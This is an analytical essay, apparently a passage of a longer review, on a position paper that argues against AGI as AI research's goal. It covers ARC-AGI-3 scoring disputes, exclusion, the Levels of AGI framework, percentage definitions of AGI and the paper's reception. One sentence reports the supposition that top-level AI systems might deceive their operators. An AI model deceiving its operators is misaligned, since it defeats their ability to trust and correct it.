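The ARC-AGI tests grew out of François Chollet's work on measuring intelligence and were partly an attempt to do better. They consist of unfamiliar puzzles that people find easy. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs them, replaces each version as AI improves. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues were "somewhat skeptical" that the benefits would outweigh the harm from another race for scores.

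The race did follow. ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, puts a system into a simple game without telling it the rules or the goal. In July OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved long-open mathematical problems, did badly on the benchmark. OpenAI's researchers found that the official set-up did not preserve the model's reasoning between moves. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the fix, which included keeping that reasoning and compressing long histories.

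The same difference in set-up partly explains why Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on this test in September. The standard set-up lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the two scores also come from different levels of reasoning effort. At the level used for the 99.9% score, Astra scored 54.8% with the standard set-up.

OpenAI's launch announcement used the 99.9% figure and said that Astra "saturates" the test. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, reported that ARC Prize revised five metrics after the launch. The article's headline overstates the set-up's role. The set-up did not solve the puzzles, and a person who had to forget their reasoning after every move would also do worse. But a company that can choose between set-ups has an incentive to advertise the better result,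 and a reader who sees only one number cannot tell how much the set-up contributed.

According to the AGI Society, ARC Prize itself warned that saturating the test would not prove AGI. Marcus (2026) agreed in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* and expected problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

OpenAI also learned from the tests that discarding a model's reasoning had hidden much of its ability. ARC Prize found that Astra wrote down the rules of an unfamiliar game in its own compact notation and used them to plan. On 96% of levels, it needed fewer actions than the median human tester. Marcus, who had argued for years that AI needs explicit models of this kind, called the finding vindicating.

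Small teams benefited as well. ARC Prize released the results of its annual competition on December 4. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the contest on the previous version, ARC-AGI-2, with 91.25%, up from a winning score of 24.03% a year earlier. All the winning programs are open source and run without an internet connection, so others can study and reuse them.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues were therefore right that ARC would become another contest for publicity, but the evidence so far suggests the contest was worth having. It exposed a weakness that other tests had missed and rewarded people outside the largest companies.

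In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, made a related complaint about scores and goals in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as benchmarks, because a solution is only a proxy for understanding. A correct proof is worth more than a puzzle score because it establishes something new. But if nobody can learn from the proof, a company can claim success while mathematicians gain much less than they hoped.

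### Normalized Exclusion

The last trap, Normalized Exclusion, is accepting as normal that a narrow group sets the goals of AI research. The authors argue that this harms the people left out and also makes the technology worse, because developers miss problems that others would have noticed. They describe three forms of exclusion.

The first is the exclusion of communities. In 2015, image-recognition software labeled Black people as gorillas, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues write that the problem persisted more than eight years later in systems from several large companies. They think exclusion matters more with AGI, because its proponents promise a system that will do an extraordinary range of tasks for almost everyone, yet they consult few of the people it is meant to serve.

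Developers also leave other disciplines out of decisions about what to build, though they may ask doctors or social scientists to check an answer or label data. The paper connects this to tools that claim to predict individual behavior, such as whether a defendant will commit a crime if released before trial. Companies have sold such tools without good evidence that they work. Pursuing AGI may encourage this exclusion, since a developer who expects to replace a field's experts has less reason to ask for their advice. The Fields medallists' statement fits this account because specialists were objecting to how companies from outside academic mathematics were using its problems, although many communities are less able than mathematicians to make their objections heard.

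The third form of exclusion is unequal computing power. Even leading universities have only a fraction of what large companies use, so companies have more say over what the field attempts. Two developments since the paper appeared have reduced the gap in access. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have also stayed close to the frontier. In December the researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models.

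Spending supports the opposite conclusion. In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy an additional $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft. A year later, by Bloomberg's count, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, mostly on data centers and related costs, with some leases lasting up to 30 years. Studying models is also expensive while they are new. The run in which Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 cost about $26,000.

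Cheap models let far more people use, test and adapt AI than could in 2025. But this trap concerns influence over what companies train next, and cheap models give those people little of it. A university group can download a model three months behind the frontier, but it cannot choose a different purpose for the next one. The ARC competition shows that small teams can still do important work when someone else sets a goal that doesn't require a data center.

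It is less clear that AGI is to blame. Companies would also build data centers to meet demand for chatbots and programming tools, and a company that stopped using the term could keep ignoring the same people.

Wider participation also has drawbacks. Consultation takes time, and the authors acknowledge that technical complexity makes it hard for non-experts to contribute. The people who volunteer may not represent everyone else, and some professions may oppose a useful tool because it threatens their income. How much delay is justified depends on the decision. Public consultation would add little to a proof in number theory, but it matters more for a tool that advises judges on whom to release, because the tool's mistakes harm defendants, who may know about problems its designers have missed.

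Participation may also leave people as divided as before. Patients who want early access to a diagnostic tool and doctors who want longer trials can understand each other fully and still disagree, and then somebody has to decide. The paper gives no rule for such cases. It argues that institutions should be able to justify a decision to the people it affects, which does not require everyone to agree. But consulting people does little to justify a decision if they have no power to change it.

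## Better definitions, rival goals and the paper's reception

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend specificity, pluralism and inclusion as ways to avoid the traps. They then defend these recommendations against the alternative they take most seriously, keeping AGI as the goal but defining it better.

### The three recommendations

Specificity means describing scientific, engineering and social goals precisely enough that outsiders can judge them. The authors warn of "conceptual arbitrage", in which people understand a goal differently, developers settle the details to suit themselves, and everyone else may believe that a system does something it does not. Mitchell told Hendrix that policymakers could apply this advice by asking what a technology should be useful for and what its makers would have to demonstrate for each use.

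Pluralism means pursuing many worthwhile goals by many routes. For example, the field could spread its computing power more evenly among research programs instead of putting most of it into AGI. The paper does not name anyone who could make this happen. Companies own most of the computing power, and nobody allocates it for the field as a whole. The paper mentions one partial remedy, the National AI Research Resource, a US program that helps researchers get access to large computers.

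As evidence for pluralism, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite research on group problem-solving, including a 2004 paper in which Lu Hong and Scott Page showed that a diverse group can outperform a group of the best individual problem solvers. But everyone in Hong and Page's model works on the same problem and agrees on which solutions are better. The result supports a variety of methods, which a field could have while sharing a single goal. The case for a variety of goals rests more on the position paper's other argument, that people hold different values.

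Inclusion means letting more people help choose goals, including users, experts in other fields, people the research affects and workers who label data. It works better when the goals are specific. A patient may have little to say about AGI, but can say whether a tool that reads scans should miss fewer tumors or raise fewer false alarms.

### Levels of AGI

The paper's main example of the alternative view is "Levels of AGI", by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Shane Legg. They reviewed nine definitions and concluded that a good one should describe the path to AGI as well as the endpoint. They rate an AI system's performance on a scale based on the standard for driving automation, which runs from no automation to a car that drives itself everywhere. They separately classify the system as narrow or general.

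| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator | People doing online tasks for pay |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
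| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None yet |

The examples date from September 2023. The percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill, so testers would compare a system's English writing only with the writing of adults who are literate and fluent in English. A general system must handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Another scale covers autonomy, from a tool under a person's full control to an independent agent. Morris and colleagues keep this scale separate because people can choose not to let a capable system act alone.

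Morris and colleagues fit several rival definitions into this scheme, matching the one in OpenAI's charter with the Exceptional level and Legg's older one with the Competent level. Someone who hears that AGI is near can then ask which level the speaker means.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cautiously acknowledge these strengths. They write that the framework "arguably" eases the Illusion of Consensus, because it separates disagreements about goals, predictions and risks. They add that one could also see it as easing Presuming Value-Neutrality. If a standard connects each level with specific risks, readers can see which harms its makers want to prevent. For instance, Morris and colleagues associate the Expert level with job displacement and the top two levels with systems that might deceive their operators. The position paper does not claim that this approach must fail.

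The framework is still incomplete because Morris and colleagues did not propose a benchmark or settle which tasks count, how many a system must master and whether any are compulsory. In one place they require a given level of performance on "most" tasks, and in another they expect the share to be very high. The difference affects how a model is rated. A model that performs at the 90th percentile on 70 of 100 tasks and at the 40th on the other 30 is an Expert AGI if a simple majority is enough. If it must reach a level's threshold on 90 tasks, it is only Emerging, the level below Competent.

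The comparison with cars is also loose. The driving levels describe how much of a single task the car does instead of the driver. A scale of general intelligence has to combine many tasks, and people disagree about which ones matter.

Later work has criticized other parts of the scheme. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected that it treats generality as all or nothing. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), they propose five levels of generality instead. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) examines how well various definitions could settle a disputed claim of AGI, and rates the scheme highly for being explicit about generality and autonomy. But it finds no established procedure for revising the levels or choosing benchmarks, and notes that these decisions remain tied to Google DeepMind, which would be helping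 to set the criteria for a goal it is competing to reach.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up published by Google DeepMind in March 2026, divides thinking into ten faculties, such as perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. AI systems and people would do the same private tasks under the same conditions, and an independent third party would audit the tasks and results. Testers would then plot where each system falls within the human range on each faculty. The resulting profile would show a low score for learning even if the score for reasoning were high.

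Burnell and colleagues also propose changing the comparison group from adults skilled at each task to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. A model could draft contracts better than half of that sample and still be much worse than an ordinary lawyer. "Better than the median person" is therefore often an easier standard in the new framework than in the old one.

Burnell and colleagues report large gaps in the available tests of attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition, the ability to monitor and control one's own thinking. They are developing new tests with academics. They also write that such tests cannot replace testing a system on the work it will do. This is close to Mitchell's advice to policymakers, but Burnell and colleagues still regard AGI as a critical milestone.

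### AGI as a percentage

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, reduced progress towards AGI to a single number. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. They derived ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed by studying which test scores rise and fall together. Each ability is worth 10% of the total, and they adapted tests of human abilities to measure them. A score of 100% counts as AGI.

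GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories. OpenAI has since replaced them with much stronger models, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

This method largely answers the complaint that nobody can test a claim about AGI, but someone still has to choose the weights, which is a value judgment. If long-term memory storage counted for 30% of the total and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would have scored 44%. If memory storage were left out of the total, it would have scored 63%. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, which is reasonable, but doing simple tasks quickly then counts as much as reasoning. A total can also hide a serious weakness, since a system that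 could not store any new memories could still score 90%.

Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score measures human-level thinking rather than economic value, and does not directly predict automation. A machine could therefore score 100% and still not meet OpenAI's economic definition of AGI. Defining one kind of AGI precisely does not settle which kind a laboratory should pursue.

### Three rebuttals

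Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give three reasons for preferring their recommendations to a better definition of AGI. The first is that people often adopt AGI as a north star because they want a single, large-scale vision for the field, and a single vision conflicts with specificity and pluralism.

Wanting a single vision is only one reason to pursue AGI, and a field can pursue AGI and many other goals at once. AI research already does, since most respondents to the AAAI survey prioritized other goals. Some physicists have spent decades looking for a unified theory of the fundamental forces, while most have worked on other problems.

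The real conflict is over resources. Chips training a frontier model cannot also run climate simulations, and a doctoral student has to choose a topic. Even this conflict is partial, because one general model can help with many specific projects. The rebuttal is therefore a good argument against ranking AGI above every other goal, but not against including it among several. It also depends on pluralism being desirable, which someone who wants a unifying vision would dispute.

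The paper's argument about hype would apply even if AGI had a perfect definition. "Intelligence" and "generality" sound useful for almost any purpose, so people can attach their hopes or fears to AGI and use them to ask for more power and money. The announcements of September 2026 support this argument, because Brockman and Huang both talked about the arrival of AGI without citing one of DeepMind's levels or a percentage score, though they could have.

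Dropping the term might not help much, though, because people can hype another one instead. At the White House in January 2025, Masayoshi Son was already promising "artificial superintelligence" as the next step after AGI, as Hendrix quoted him. The name "artificial intelligence" contains one of the two words that worry the authors, yet they do not propose renaming the field. They could answer that people expect less from a field's name than from its goal.

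Definitions also make it easier to check and challenge claims about AGI, though they have not made executives more careful. Anyone told in late 2025 that GPT-5 was AGI could reply that it had scored 57% under one definition, with zero for long-term memory storage.

The remaining rebuttal is that technology should serve people. If the field insists on an overarching goal, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues propose "the support and benefit of human beings". This goal is less specific than they say goals should be, because it leaves open who should benefit, by how much, and who may be made worse off. Almost everyone also agrees with it already, so a company could adopt it without changing anything it does. OpenAI's mission, for example, as quoted by Morris and colleagues, is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity".

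The authors partly answer this by offering the goal only as a fallback and pointing out that there are established ways to check whether a technology meets the needs of patients, consumers or scholars. If a hospital buys software to plan its shifts, for example, researchers can measure whether patients wait less and whether more nurses quit. But if patients gain and nurses lose, these measurements won't settle whether the software is a benefit overall. The authors would rely on democratic deliberation to decide such questions, with accountability to the people affected. Deliberation is a way of choosing goals, so the field would still need the goals themselves.

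Defenders of AGI can argue that if "benefiting people" can be vague because researchers will set specific goals under it, so can AGI. But benefiting people is worthwhile in itself, while AGI is worthwhile mainly for what it might do for people. This is a good reason to judge AGI research by its benefits, but showing that AGI is a poor way to produce them would require a comparison with other uses of the same money and talent.

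### A different north star

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and two colleagues, including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, reject AGI but keep the idea of a single north star. They argue that AGI is a confused goal because its usual model, the human mind, is not general. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but he plays badly compared with a computer. On this view, people think they are general because they do not notice what they cannot do.

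Their replacement, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, is a system that can learn to outperform people at any human task and can learn useful tasks that people cannot do. They would measure progress by how quickly it learns. They expect specialized systems to outperform a single system built to do everything, citing the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which, roughly, no learning method is best for every possible problem.

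Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk had objected to the claim that people are not general. They argued that the brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

That is true, but the "no free lunch" theorem covers all possible problems, most of which interest no one and some of which have no pattern to learn. It therefore shows little about how broad a system can be on problems that people care about. General-purpose models solved long-open mathematical problems in 2026, which also suggests that a broad system can perform at a very high level.

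Goldfeder and colleagues restrict the non-human tasks in their new goal to those with "utility", but do not define the term. They mention economic value and social agreement as possibilities, and consider the choice largely separate from their argument. For Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, deciding which tasks are worth doing is central. If one system takes a day to learn to predict crop disease and a month to learn to price advertisements, and another does the reverse, which has made more progress depends on how much each task matters.

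Goldfeder and colleagues want a greater variety of methods, which is half of what the position paper means by pluralism. Like the position paper, they complain that people do not agree on what AGI is. But they do not cite it, so theirs is a competing proposal rather than a reply.

### Reception

Much of the public discussion of the paper has come from its own authors, so it is not independent evidence that the paper persuaded anyone. Three authors spoke to Hendrix in March 2025, and Salvaggio wrote an article presenting the argument to policymakers.

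Parmy Olson made a similar case that March in her Bloomberg Opinion column *Tech Giants, Stop Trying to Build Godlike AI*. Olson (2025) compared the race for ever-larger models with the building of the atomic bomb, which J. Robert Oppenheimer came to regret, and warned that the benefits were "far from certain". Yet she opens the column by crediting ChatGPT to Sam Altman's wish to build a god. If she is right, the goal has already produced something that hundreds of millions of people chose to use, and anyone arguing against the goal has to count that as a benefit.

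Other critics focus on power. In *The Myth of AGI*, published by Tech Policy Press, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender call the term a "vague signifier" for a technology that will somehow bring endless abundance. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that the US government, under both Biden and Trump, has used investment, executive authority and regulatory inaction to help American companies in a race to AGI. Both pieces support the view that talk of AGI has political effects, but neither tests the claim that it makes research worse.

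A reply from researchers who want to keep AGI as the goal, answering each of the six traps, would be a better test of the paper's argument. None of the work on definitions described here does that. Morris and colleagues revised their framework in September 2025, after the position paper appeared, and renamed the fourth level from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional", but did not address the paper's objections.

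Research on position papers suggests that this one may not state what observation would undermine its position. *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks* (Yang, Li and Liu, 2026) examined 191 submissions to ICML and NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference. An AI model classified the papers, and a second model and a human annotator checked its work. Only one paper explicitly stated such an observation. About 75% mainly proposed improvements to an existing practice, and 17% proposed a new direction.

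Yang and colleagues compared these submissions with well-known works that had changed the direction of machine learning. Those works usually gave other researchers something to build on, test against or dispute. AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, showed what deep neural networks could do, and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) described experiments that others could run. The examples also include Richard Sutton's short essay "The Bitter Lesson" and "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 critique of large language models, co-written by Mitchell, that gave later critics a shared vocabulary. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the team chose the famous examples by hand.

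The AGI paper is among the 191 in the audit, but Yang and colleagues do not discuss it individually, so applying their finding to it is an inference. The AGI paper names six traps, which gives researchers a vocabulary, as "Stochastic Parrots" did, but it does not include a tool they could start using. One possible tool is a one-page form on which authors state their goal, whom it should help and what result would count as failure. Reviewers could try the form on papers that invoke AGI and on similar papers that do not. If the forms for the AGI papers had more blank answers, that would be direct evidence that AGI makes goal setting worse.
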